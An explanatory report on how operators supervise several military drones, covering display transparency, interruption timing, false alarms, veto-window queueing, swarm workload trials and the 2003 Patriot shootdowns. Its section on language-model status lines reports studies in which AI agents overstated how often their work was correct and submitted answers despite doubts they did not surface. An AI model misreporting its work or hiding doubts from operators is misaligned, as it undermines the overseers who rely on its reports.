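The same faults would be easy to build into a drone display. Suppose drone 4 turns for home because its battery is low. Its label changes from AUTO to RTL, flashes for five seconds, and then looks like the other seven labels. A better label would read "Going home: low battery" and stay highlighted until the operator selected the drone. If the camera failed, the display should read "No picture since 14:12". A blank square would be easy to overlook, and leaving the last good picture on screen would be worse because it would look current.

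### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how far a display lets the operator see what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. At the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divided the information that a display might provide into three levels:

- **Level 1:** the machine's current state, goal and plan
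- **Level 2:** its reasons, including the constraints it took into account
- **Level 3:** the results it expects, how likely they are, and how uncertain the forecast is

For drone 2, which has just found a large object in a farmyard, a full status report might read:

> **Level 1.** Drone 2 is circling a farmyard at 300 m to identify a large object. Next, it will photograph the object from the south. It will ask you before reporting a launcher. **Level 2.** The outline resembles a rocket launcher, but a tarpaulin hides one end. Drone 2 is staying at 300 m because it has no permission to fly lower. **Level 3.** The picture from the south should arrive at 14:33. In trials, one such picture was enough to identify the object about 6 times in 10. Drone 2 has enough fuel to stay until 14:50.

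Showing the reason (level 2) lets the operator correct it. If the operator knows that no friendly aircraft are near the farm, they can give drone 2 permission to descend, which would probably settle the question sooner. Without the reason, the operator would see only a drone circling at 300 metres and might assume that it had to stay at that height.

Level 3 lets the operator plan ahead. If the picture is due at 14:33, the operator can spend the next two minutes on drone 7 and come back in time. The fuel figure also gives the latest time drone 2 could try another angle.

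But the three parts come to 87 words for each drone, or about 700 for all eight, which would take around three minutes to read. By then, some of it would be out of date. Chen and colleagues don't always require all three levels, and suggest that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result. For the permanent display, "Drone 2: identifying object in farmyard. Next: photo from south" is probably enough. The operator could read eight lines of that length in about 20 seconds and open the rest for any drone that looked odd.

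The best way to show uncertainty is less clear. After reviewing the research, Chen and colleagues suggested using ranges or pictures instead of bare probabilities, and giving the chance of mission success rather than failure. They based the second suggestion on evidence that people make worse decisions when they are thinking about losses. That suggestion seems unwise for drone 2, because an operator deciding about a farmyard needs to think about how the identification could be wrong.

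### What the experiments found

When a machine proposes a plan, a good display has to help the operator accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan is right** | Correct acceptance | A good plan goes to waste |
| **The plan is wrong** | A bad plan goes ahead | Correct rejection |

Mercado and colleagues tested both in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Each participant directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles through 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. In every mission, the software recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. The first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

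Performance improved as transparency increased. Participants' workload didn't rise, and they took no longer to respond, even though extra information usually takes time to read.

Participants' trust in the software also rose, although the software was wrong equally often at every level. This may have been sensible, since participants who could see what a plan was based on could better judge when to rely on it. But it also means that the display alone can raise trust. An operator who trusted the software more and stopped checking its plans would be worse off than one with a less informative screen.

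Selkowitz and colleagues tested displays for the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot mule that carries supplies for foot soldiers. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while keeping track of the robot. Each of them used four displays in varying order:

- basic information, such as the robot's location, goal and resources
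- the same, plus the main reason for its current action
- both of these, plus forecasts of its resources and arrival time
- all of the above, plus marks showing how uncertain the information was

Participants predicted the robot's future state better with the forecasts than with either simpler display. They also understood its reasoning better than when the display gave the reason without the forecasts. Perhaps a reason such as "saving fuel" makes more sense next to an estimate of how much fuel will be left. The effects were modest, accounting for roughly 6 to 10% of the variation in scores.

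The uncertainty marks brought no further improvement. Trust was highest with the forecasts and slightly, but not significantly, lower when the marks were added. Workload was about the same throughout. Participants only monitored the robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether higher trust would have led them to accept bad plans.

Extra information has also made people more complacent. RoboLeader, another experimental program, recommended changes to a convoy's route while participants handled several other tasks. In one experiment, giving a reason made participants less likely to accept its advice complacently, but adding further, ambiguous detail made them more complacent again. In a second experiment, where participants knew more about their surroundings, reasons made little difference.

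Helldin and colleagues found another drawback in a 2014 experiment on classifying targets. Participants who could see how accurate and uncertain the sensors were chose correctly more often and trusted the system more, but they took longer and had a higher workload. That trade-off could be worthwhile when an operator has one farmyard picture to judge, but not when there are forty.

The reviews disagree on how well transparency works. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reported that operators' performance consistently improved as the software became more transparent. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies for Australia's defence research agency. It also found that giving reasons generally helped, but that additional information sometimes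 made performance worse and that the results for trust and usability were inconsistent.

Bhaskara's more cautious reading seems better, partly because Chen and colleagues were largely summarising their own laboratory's work on their own model. Even the finding about trust is less clear than Mercado and colleagues' summary suggests. Bhaskara reports that trust in their experiment rose only when the display included uncertainty. With the robot mule, including uncertainty added nothing. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies, also found that trust rose with transparency only up to a point.

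The results may differ partly because participants had different tasks. Those in Mercado and colleagues' experiment had to choose between plans, so information about a plan's weaknesses could change their answer, while people watching the robot mule had no comparable choice to make. "More transparency" also meant different things across the experiments, from a forecast to a fuzzy ring around an icon. The third level of Chen and colleagues' model groups forecasts with uncertainty, although the two may have opposite effects.

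Operators' preferences alone are not enough to determine which display is best. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated another interface for unmanned vehicles. Showing uncertainty seemed to make it less pleasant to use, but participants performed better and relied more on its key parts.

Daronnat (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that explanations describing the situation had a more positive effect on people than ones telling them what to do. For drone 2, this favours the message "a tarpaulin hides one end" over "look again before approving".

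A reasonable design for the valley would always show each drone's task and next step, add the reason whenever a drone departs from its plan, and show uncertainty only where it could change a decision. For example, it would show the uncertainty in drone 2's identification but not in drone 3's forecast of a four-minute delay.

### Naming the job

Most drones' modes are named after what the autopilot is doing, such as holding a position or following a list of waypoints. Operators usually think about jobs, such as searching the eastern farms. Translating between the two takes effort, and an operator with eight drones has to do it for each one.

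IMPACT, a prototype control station from a US Department of Defense research programme, reduces this effort by using "plays". Like a play in American football, each is a prepared manoeuvre for several participants. The operator calls a play with a short command, often spoken, and can modify the play. The software may also suggest plays, and it works out which vehicles to send and by which routes.

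A display built around plays can show one job where there would otherwise be three drones:

> **Search the eastern farms**  
> **Who:** Drones 2, 4 and 6. Drone 6 replaced drone 7 at 14:12.  
> **Progress:** 11 of 18 farms photographed. Drone 2 is taking a second look at one.  
> **Next:** Drone 4 starts on the riverside farms at about 14:40.  
> **Ends:** When all 18 are done, at 16:00, or if fewer than two drones remain.  
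> **Waiting for you:** Nothing.

The count of farms is more useful than "61% complete" because the remaining seven may be the farthest away. The conditions for ending matter because the operator can see from them when the drones will stop on their own. A crew that flew past the start of their descent might not have done so if the display had shown "Descent starts only after you update the cruise altitude".

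A play can also hide changes the operator didn't command. If the software swaps one drone for another under the same heading, the operator may not notice, so the example records the replacement. The play's name can mislead too. An operator may think "search" means looking from 300 metres, when the play's designer included low passes over parked vehicles. The operator should be able to open a list of everything the play permits, and should ideally have reviewed it before takeoff.

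Chen and colleagues collected several ideas for drawing this information on the map. A prototype called FLEX-IT shows a proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid once the operator confirms it. Kilgore and Voshell proposed making a vehicle's icon larger the sooner it could reach a target, and more opaque the better its equipment suited the task. An operator could then quickly see why the software had not chosen the nearest drone.

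They also suggested showing fuel as a block of small squares, with a red line marking the reserve. If a new plan would use some of the reserve, the squares it would use turn red before the operator agrees to the plan. Checking the squares should be quicker than subtracting one number from another, especially when the operator is checking the fifth drone in a row.

Too many symbols would be like a new language for the operator to learn. One icon that Chen and colleagues describe uses colours, panels and positions to show five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. They warn that it takes a long time to learn, and that two versions with different meanings can look almost identical. Many of these designs are proposals, and they called for experiments to compare them. Until somebody has tested the icons on tired operators, short words are the safer choice for anything that affects an attack.

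### Explaining a drone that is out of contact

When a drone loses its link, the ground station can show only what the drone last reported and what it should be doing now according to its instructions. If the display mixes the two, the operator could easily mistake a guess for a fact.

In Kilgore and Voshell's design, as Chen and colleagues describe it, a red X and a time label mark where contact ended. A dashed line leads to the drone's original destination, which also has a red X. A new dashed line shows where the drone will go under its instructions while it has no link, and a solid circle shows where it will go once contact returns.

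The wording should also distinguish what is known from what is predicted. "Drone 7: searching the western farms" would present a prediction as fact, even if it turned out to be true. "No contact since 14:08. Should be searching the western farms until about 14:45, then flying home" makes clear which part is prediction. If the ground station draws the drone moving along its expected route, the icon should look different from a live one, because a drone that has departed from its instructions could be 10 kilometres away after ten minutes at 60 kilometres an hour.

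While the link is down, the operator can't get answers to Wiener's questions from the drone, so its behaviour has to be explained before the mission, after it, or both. Before takeoff, the officer and operator can go through the lost-link instructions on a map and work out where the drone will be five minutes after losing contact at a given point, which permissions it will lose, and what will make it turn for home. An operator who has done this can predict the drone's behaviour without a message from it. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied could often recite how a system worked but couldn't apply that knowledge in flight, so several short examples would probably be better than a page of rules.

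When contact returns, drone 7 should first report anything that differed from those expectations. "Left the search area at 14:31 to avoid a storm; five farms not photographed" is more useful than a chronological list of its positions over half an hour. The drone should also have recorded its reason at the time, because a reason that software infers later from the route may sound convincing but not be what caused the turn.

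An explanation after the mission can improve the next set of instructions and help investigators establish who understood what, but it comes too late for anyone to intervene. So when a drone can report less during a mission, it matters more what its instructions let it do alone.

### When a language model writes the status line

A language model could summarize eight streams of data in a few readable sentences and answer an operator's questions, such as "Why has drone 4 turned round?" The danger is that its summaries and answers may not match what the drones are doing.

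A model's status report can mislead an operator in several ordinary ways. The model may receive the mission plan but not the autopilot's latest mode, so it reports that drone 4 is searching when the autopilot has already sent it home with a low battery. It may leave out the one drone that matters because the other seven are behaving normally. It may also invent a plausible reason for a detour, such as rain, because rain explained the previous three. Such an error is harder to notice than a broken gauge, which tends to look broken, because nothing in the sentence would give the operator cause to doubt it.

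If a language model also plans the drones' actions, asking it for the reason may not help much, because its explanation is more generated text and may not match what led to the plan.

An AI agent's account of its own work can be unreliable. In the tests described earlier, the models that Kaddour and colleagues studied greatly overestimated how often their work was correct, so a status line reading "task completed" would often have been false if it had relied on their judgement.

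In Trinh and colleagues' tests, one agent sometimes submitted answers despite doubts in its written reasoning. Somebody reading only the answers would have missed those doubts. A short summary can hide a doubt from the operator in the same way, by shortening "probably a launcher, though one end is hidden" to "launcher found".

Those tests involved programming and databases, so they don't give an error rate for drone summaries. A buyer could measure that rate by recording what the autopilots did during trials and comparing each generated sentence with the record. The error count should include omissions as well as false statements, because a summary can leave out drone 4's return even if every statement in it is true.

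For now, ordinary software should fill in each drone's task, mode, position, fuel and next step from the same data that controls the drone. A language model can help the operator search that information or put a long history into plain words, with the source and time of each fact one click away. Its text should look different from the measured status and never replace it. If the model writes "Drone 4 is searching" while the measured status reads "Going home: low battery", the operator can at least see that one of them is wrong.

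## Deciding when to interrupt, and how many vehicles one operator can supervise

An operator can miss information on even a clear display while looking at another part of it, so the system sometimes has to interrupt. An interruption can do harm even when the message is useful. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes how air traffic control interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew's preflight checklist at Detroit with new taxiing instructions and a warning about possible wind shear. The crew never returned to the checklist, took off without setting the flaps properly, and crashed.

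### Which messages should interrupt

Whether a message should interrupt the operator depends on whether the operator can act on it and how much worse things may get if the message is delayed.

| When the operator should see it | Examples from the valley | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Helicopters enter the valley while drone 5 is flying low; drone 2 asks to report the farmyard | A few minutes' delay could cost lives |
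| At the next pause | Drone 5 asks to cross its boundary, with eight minutes left; drone 7 has had no link for two minutes | The operator should act, but can finish something else first |
| On the display only | Drone 3 flies around the rain; drone 4 finishes photographing a farm | The operator has nothing to do |

A notification can be more urgent than a request. The helicopter warning needs no decision, because drone 5's permission to fly low ends automatically, but the operator should check at once that the drone is climbing. Drone 5's boundary request can wait, even though it needs a decision.

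A message can also become more urgent. The boundary request arrives at 14:22 and expires at 14:30, so the system might only show it beside the drone's icon until 14:27, then interrupt the operator. Drone 7's lost link should appear on the display immediately, but needn't interrupt the operator during the drone's two-minute hold.

An easily missed drawback of veto windows is that every proposal has to interrupt the operator, because silence counts as approval. Drone 6's change of search area isn't urgent, but if the operator has only 60 seconds to stop it, they have to look at it right away.

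### Four ways to time an interruption

McFarlane gives the example of a person who navigates one drone while eight software agents look for news that could affect its mission. The agents could interrupt in four ways:

- **Immediate:** the agent breaks in, and the operator must deal with it before going back to the drone.
- **Negotiated:** the agent signals that it has a message, and the operator chooses when to open it.
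- **Mediated:** another program holds the message until it judges that the operator can cope with it.
- **Scheduled:** messages arrive at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

McFarlane compared these methods by having 36 volunteers play a video game. They moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. Each diplomat had to bounce three times, in three places, to reach safety, so players had to keep track of several at once. In each round of four and a half minutes, 80 small puzzles about matching shapes or colours interrupted the game. Each puzzle covered the whole game, and the diplomats kept falling while players couldn't see them.

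In the negotiated version, a brief flash announced each puzzle and the player decided when to open it. The mediated version mostly held puzzles back until few diplomats were in the air. The scheduled version delivered puzzles in batches every 25 seconds.

| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Puzzles answered promptly | Immediate | Negotiated and scheduled |
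| Puzzles completed | Immediate and mediated | Negotiated and scheduled |
| Puzzles answered correctly | Any of the other three | Immediate |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Fewest wrong key presses | Negotiated and scheduled | Immediate |
| Players' preference | Negotiated and mediated | Immediate and scheduled |

McFarlane recommends negotiated interruptions in general, and immediate ones when small differences in promptness are critical. This advice is only tentative for drone operators. The game and the puzzles in the experiment were unrelated, whereas a message about drone 5 may change what the operator should do with drone 6. The mediating software was also very simple, judging the player's workload by counting falling diplomats. A more sophisticated program might work better, but the operator would have to supervise it too.

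Negotiated timing suits messages that can wait for a pause. Its main weakness is that people put messages off. Some players let the puzzles pile up until the game went quiet, then cleared them all at once. Putting off messages with real deadlines could be disastrous, so drone 5's request interrupts the operator at 14:27 if it is still waiting. Scheduled timing could work for routine summaries, such as how many farms the drones have photographed.

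The display should also help the operator resume the interrupted task. McFarlane noticed that some players seemed to follow the hidden game in their heads and resumed it almost immediately, while others had to work out where everybody was. Players' own ratings of how well they handled interruptions didn't predict their performance, so asking operators whether they need this help is probably not useful. After the operator answers drone 5's request, the ground station could return to the previous drone and highlight what has changed.

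### How false alarms teach people to ignore alerts

*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms, which signal an emergency that isn't happening, from nuisance alarms, which are annoying because they ignore context. If drone 2 reports irrigation pipes as a launcher, that is a false alarm. If drone 8 sounds a low-battery alert ten seconds before landing, that is a nuisance alarm, because the battery really is low but the alert interrupts the operator as needlessly as a false alarm would.

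An operator who has checked twenty alerts and found nothing will reasonably expect the next one to be false too, and may sensibly spend their limited time on something else. If that alert is real, they could miss it.

Researchers divide dependence on an alerting system into compliance, which means acting as if there is a problem when an alert sounds, and reliance, which means acting as if there is no problem when the system is silent. In experiments published by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in 2007, false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, while missed problems reduced only reliance. On that evidence, if a drone keeps raising false alarms about farm equipment, its operator will start ignoring its alerts and also spend time checking for things it would have reported.

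Studies of drivers are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were highly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often when false alarm rates differed. People may ignore an alert for reasons other than its past accuracy, such as being able to see the road clearly themselves.

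*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that an earlier alert gives people more time to prepare but is more likely to be a false alarm, because the threat may disappear. For example, if the ground station predicts that drones 3 and 4 will collide in three minutes, one of them will probably turn before then. The station could show the predicted crossing on the map immediately and interrupt the operator only if both drones are still on course a minute later.

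### How reliable an alert must be

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens had participants fly a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring the drone's systems. Automated aids helped them, but sometimes raised false alarms or missed problems. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled results from many such experiments and estimated that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%) before people do better with it than without it.

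Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with stricter methods, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They put the threshold at 65%, but with a much wider interval, from 39% to 72%. The more recent *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* still cites the rule of thumb, giving a threshold of 70 to 75%, and adds that people often keep relying on a flawed aid to save mental effort for other tasks.

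The 70% threshold depends on two studies by the same research group, which used similar flying tasks. They produced every result in Rein and colleagues' data in which an aid made people perform worse, so without them there would be no threshold to estimate. But one of them was Dixon and Wickens' drone experiment, which resembles the eight-drone job more than baggage screening does. In that experiment, an aid that was right 64% of the time made performance worse, and one that was right 80% of the time made little difference. A buyer should therefore treat 70% as a bare minimum.

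"Right 70% of the time" is also a poor way to specify a detector when its targets are rare. Suppose the drones photograph 1,000 objects in an afternoon, ten of them launchers. The drones' software detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags only 5% of the other objects.

| | Launchers | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | About 50 |
| No alert | 1 | About 940 |

The software classifies about 95% of the objects correctly, but 50 of its 59 alerts are false. Software that never raised an alert would classify 99% of the objects correctly.

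Catching the tenth launcher would barely raise the share of alerts that are true. To make half of them true, the designer would have to cut the rate of wrongly flagged objects from 5% to about 0.9%. Taking a second picture before alerting anyone could help a lot. If the second picture had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of those in the first, about eight alerts would be true and two or three false. But the drones would miss two launchers instead of one, and the mistakes wouldn't be fully independent, because a trailer of pipes may look like a launcher from both sides.

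An aid can be useful even when many of its alerts are false. In one of the studies that Rein and colleagues analysed, only 23% of the alerts were true, but people still searched better with the aid. In another, 56% were true and people did much worse. The second aid was less reliable overall, which may explain some of the difference, but its users were also flying a simulated aircraft, while the first group only had to search. Someone with no other task can check 59 pictures, but at 45 seconds each, they would take an operator with eight drones 44 minutes.

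### When requests start to queue

Suppose each request takes the operator 45 seconds on average, with 30 seconds to read it and 15 to check the picture and answer. If each of the eight drones makes six requests an hour, the operator spends 36 minutes of that hour handling 48 requests. That is 60% of the operator's time, which sounds comfortable.

But the requests don't arrive neatly spaced. Sometimes three come within a minute and the third has to wait for the other two. The standard model of such a queue assumes that requests arrive at random and that the operator answers them in order. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones. Then:

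**average time from arrival to answer = average handling time / (1 − share of time busy)**

At six requests per drone per hour, this is 45 / 0.4, or about 112 seconds. The chance that a veto window of *w* seconds runs out before the operator answers is:

**e^(−w / average time from arrival to answer)**

For a 60-second window, that is about 59%. The table shows how quickly the figures get worse.

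| Requests per drone per hour | Share of time busy | Average time to an answer | 60-second window runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 56 seconds | 34% |
| 4 | 40% | 75 seconds | 45% |
| **6** | **60%** | **112 seconds** | **59%** |
| 8 | 80% | 225 seconds | 77% |
| **9** | **90%** | **450 seconds** | **88%** |

Going from six requests to nine increases the operator's work by half but quadruples the average time to get an answer. At ten, the operator is always busy and the queue grows without limit.

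At six requests per drone per hour, the 60-second window runs out before the operator opens the request in about 35% of cases. These would be logged as cases where a person had 60 seconds to object, although nobody had looked. A longer window is not much of a remedy, because for only 5% of requests to expire unopened, it would have to last more than five and a half minutes at that load and 22 minutes at nine requests per drone per hour.

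The real figures could be better or worse. If every request took exactly 45 seconds, the average time to an answer at six per hour would fall to 79 seconds, though the window would still close before the answer came about half the time. Waits could also be longer than the model predicts, because a band of rain can make three drones send requests at once and the model leaves out any other work the operator has. Operators can work faster when they see a queue, but probably by looking less carefully.

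A veto window is therefore of little use unless something limits the operator's load. The ground station could show veto requests first, interrupting even the request the operator is reading. Even then, if each drone opened one veto window an hour, about 30% of 60-second windows would expire before the operator answered, because many answers take longer than the 45-second average. If the question were simple enough to answer in 15 seconds on average, the figure would fall to about 2%. Drone 6's change of search area might be that simple if the operator already knows which area matters more, but the farmyard decision never would be.

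Another option is to start the 60 seconds only when the operator opens the message. The system then can't treat silence as approval from someone who hasn't seen the proposal, but drone 6 may have to wait several minutes. If it can't wait that long, it would be more honest to act and report than to offer a veto that the operator often has no chance to use.

The calculation doesn't set a maximum number of vehicles. Sixteen drones that each send three requests an hour produce the same queue as eight that each send six. An operator could in principle supervise a hundred drones if they very rarely sent requests.

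### One commander and a hundred robots

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, has tried roughly that. Its CODE programme developed software that let drones divide a mission among themselves under one commander, even when an enemy jammed their communications. In tests in Arizona in 2018, a commander gave objectives to a team of up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft, and the team kept pursuing those objectives when communications failed. DARPA's announcement covered what the aircraft could do but included no measurements of the commander's workload.

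Earlier research gave good reason to want such measurements. IEEE Spectrum quotes the roboticist Julie Adams as saying that, in earlier work with ground robots, a person's workload rose with the number of robots and overall performance often fell. Adams then worked on OFFSET, a DARPA programme for swarms of small drones and ground robots in towns.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude emphatically that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They measured the workload of two commanders, who usually took turns, during OFFSET's final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and gave orders such as "survey this building". On the main days, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones.

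Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software used these to estimate workload every five seconds. About 3% of the estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the threshold for overload.

The commander could manage so many vehicles because the vehicles needed so few individual decisions. The team prepared a mission plan beforehand, and one command could send out dozens of vehicles. Software usually chose which ones to send. The vehicles planned their own routes, and drones returned by themselves when finished.

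The overload also came in bursts, which the 3% average doesn't show. On the day important visitors came to watch, the team launched as many vehicles as possible at once, and many got in each other's way. Workload was above the threshold in 16% of the estimates from the first 35 minutes of that session and about 5% of those from the rest.

The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, long enough for four 60-second veto windows to run out one after another. It happened while the mobile network kept failing and the commander was trying to get the system working again with 30 simulated vehicles, not when the most vehicles were flying. A team that tests its request limits only when everything works would miss this kind of load.

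The commanders' comments support this. One commander felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software's choice of vehicles and forced to pick each one by hand. At one point the commander had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also included real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander said "We were flying blind" about another point, when the displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date.

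DARPA marked buildings, hostile forces and civilians with printed codes that cameras could read easily, so the commander rarely had to decide what a picture showed. The result, though impressive, therefore doesn't show that one person could judge a hundred farmyards. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that live video or less accurate recognition software could increase the workload. Their measurements of the commanders' workload also don't establish how many bad orders the commanders would have noticed.

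Both commanders had been on the project for four years and had helped develop the system. Other people watched for safety, changed batteries and passed on messages. One commander considered visual workload the largest part of the load, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a different job.

Adding a second commander had mixed effects. In the last session, the two divided the town between them, with 140 real vehicles at the launch area. One commander, whose workload the team measured, was never overloaded and found the job easier. The other found it harder, partly because they had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused something near the boundary.

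### Fighter pilots and spoken orders

In more recent trials, the supervisor has also had to fly a fighter jet. In a 2025 exercise in Florida, the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two jet-powered XQ-58A Valkyrie drones. That October, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to command an MQ-20 drone over Nevada. These flights showed that the radio links and controls work, but not how many decisions a pilot can handle in a fight.

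Supervising even two drones may be a heavy load for someone who is also flying. Suppose flying takes half of a pilot's attention, so that a 45-second request takes 90 seconds. If each drone sends six requests an hour, the average answer takes about 129 seconds, which is longer than for the full-time operator with eight drones. This is a rough estimate, and a pilot under attack might not answer at all. Requests to pilots should therefore be very rare and very short, with safe defaults if the pilot doesn't answer.

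Spoken orders could save some of that time, since saying "search the eastern farms" is quicker than selecting three drones and drawing their routes. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest, with prizes of up to $100 million, for software that would let commanders direct groups of drones in plain language.

But speaking can overload a commander too. Both OFFSET commanders said that talking to teammates increased their workload, and during the longest overload the estimated workload from speech alone was often too high. A commander who is on the radio to the artillery battery can't easily give a drone a spoken order at the same time. The software may also mistake "drone five" for "drone nine", so it should show the order on the map before carrying out anything hard to reverse. Checking the map uses up some of the time saved by speaking, and speaking doesn't help the commander tell a launcher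 from a trailer any faster.

Developers are already planning for much larger teams. *GURU* coordinates simulated groups of 200 aircraft under human supervision, though the paper presents stronger evidence for its work on aerodynamics and space operations. If each aircraft asked its supervisor one question every two hours, and each question took 45 seconds to answer, the supervisor would need 75 minutes to answer each hour's questions.

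## Testing the arrangement and recognising how it fails

The calculations about the valley use guesses, such as that a fresh operator catches 80% of the system's errors and takes 45 seconds to answer a request. A buyer can replace these guesses with measurements by putting trained operators at the ground station and sending them requests, some deliberately wrong.

### How to run the test

A test of the eight-drone station could go like this:

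1. Operators complete the same training as real crews, then pass a check of their skills.
2. They supervise eight simulated drones for a full shift, at the expected rate of requests, while also handling the radio.
3. Testers cut some links, delay some pictures and let the list of friendly units go out of date.
4. Testers plant wrong requests among the right ones. Approved reports go to a simulated artillery battery, so a mistake can't hurt anyone.
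5. At unannounced moments, testers freeze the simulation, blank the display and ask what each drone is doing and what it will do next.

Testers can easily neglect crew training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a test of new software for the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance. When such a crew does badly, nobody can tell whether the software or the training is at fault.

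The planted errors should be of several kinds, because an operator who spots every misidentified target may still miss an omission. One request might identify a trailer of irrigation pipes as a launcher, another might show a real launcher with the wrong coordinates, and a third might describe a boundary crossing but leave out the descent.

Testers should measure the share of wrong requests that operators refuse, the share of right requests they refuse, and how long they take to answer. The two shares are d and f in the formula for when a question is worth asking. Testers should also count the requests that expire before anyone answers, because an average response time can hide the worst cases.

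Testers can blank the display and ask operators what each drone is doing, but an overall score can overstate how much operators know. If six of the eight drones are searching, an operator who answers "searching" for all of them scores 75% without knowing what any particular drone is doing. Testers should therefore score the drones that have departed from their plans separately.

Questionnaires can't replace these measurements. In the Patriot test, Hawley found that testers treated the crew's performance as secondary and expected to assess it mostly with questionnaires. Operators who are new to a system often "don't know what they don't know", so they may honestly report that they understood everything.

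Even a good test probably makes operators look better than they are. People look harder for errors when they expect them to be planted, and errors may be much more frequent in the test than in service. Planting a few errors in routine simulator training later would help show whether operators have stayed careful.

### Why the approval rate says nothing

Suppose the system sends 1,000 requests, 30 of which are wrong. Two operators each refuse 30. Operator A refuses exactly the wrong ones, while operator B refuses at random.

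| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests approved** | **970** | **970** |
| Wrong requests refused | 30 | About 1 |
| Wrong requests approved | 0 | About 29 |
| Right requests refused | 0 | About 29 |

Both operators approve 97% of requests, but B refuses only 3% of the wrong ones. That is an average of 0.9 out of 30, and B has about a 40% chance of catching none of them. Requiring operators to refuse at least 3% of requests wouldn't help, because B already does.

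An ordinary log has the same weakness, because it records the operator's answer but usually not the correct one. When testers plant an error, they know the correct answer.

### How many errors to plant

An operator who catches all 30 planted errors may still miss one error in ten. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n errors is (1 − m)^n. At a miss rate of 10%, the chance of catching all 30 is about 4%, so a perfect score doesn't quite rule it out. Setting the chance at 5% gives a simple rule:

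**highest plausible miss rate after no misses ≈ 3 / n**

If all 30 errors are caught, the upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 10%. Lowering it to 1% takes 300 errors with no misses, and a single miss in 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

A test needs many planted errors only to support a claim that operators almost never miss one. If they miss 20% of errors, as in the example of the fresh operator, 30 planted errors will almost certainly reveal the problem.

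If 3% of requests are wrong, a test needs 10,000 requests to include 300 errors. At 48 requests an hour, that takes about 208 hours, or 26 operators working eight hours each. Each operator would see only about 12 errors, so the result would describe the group's average but be weak evidence about any one person. The rule also assumes that misses are independent. If the same instructor taught every operator to ignore the age of a picture, 300 errors would be less informative than they seem.

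### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operational tests of the Patriot before the 2003 Iraq war showed that its software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that crews would compensate, but no test checked whether they could. During the war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile heading straight at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired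 and killed both airmen.

Several faults had combined. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without a warning in the cockpit. A second, unencrypted identification system might have helped, but the battery didn't have its codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and knew little about what else was flying.

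The crew had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence. British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry put it at about a minute and Hawley at less than 10 seconds, while Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a veto window of about 15 seconds. These figures may cover different parts of the decision. The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile, not as failing to stop it. If that is right, the Tornado case is an example of hasty consent, which makes it weaker evidence against veto windows.

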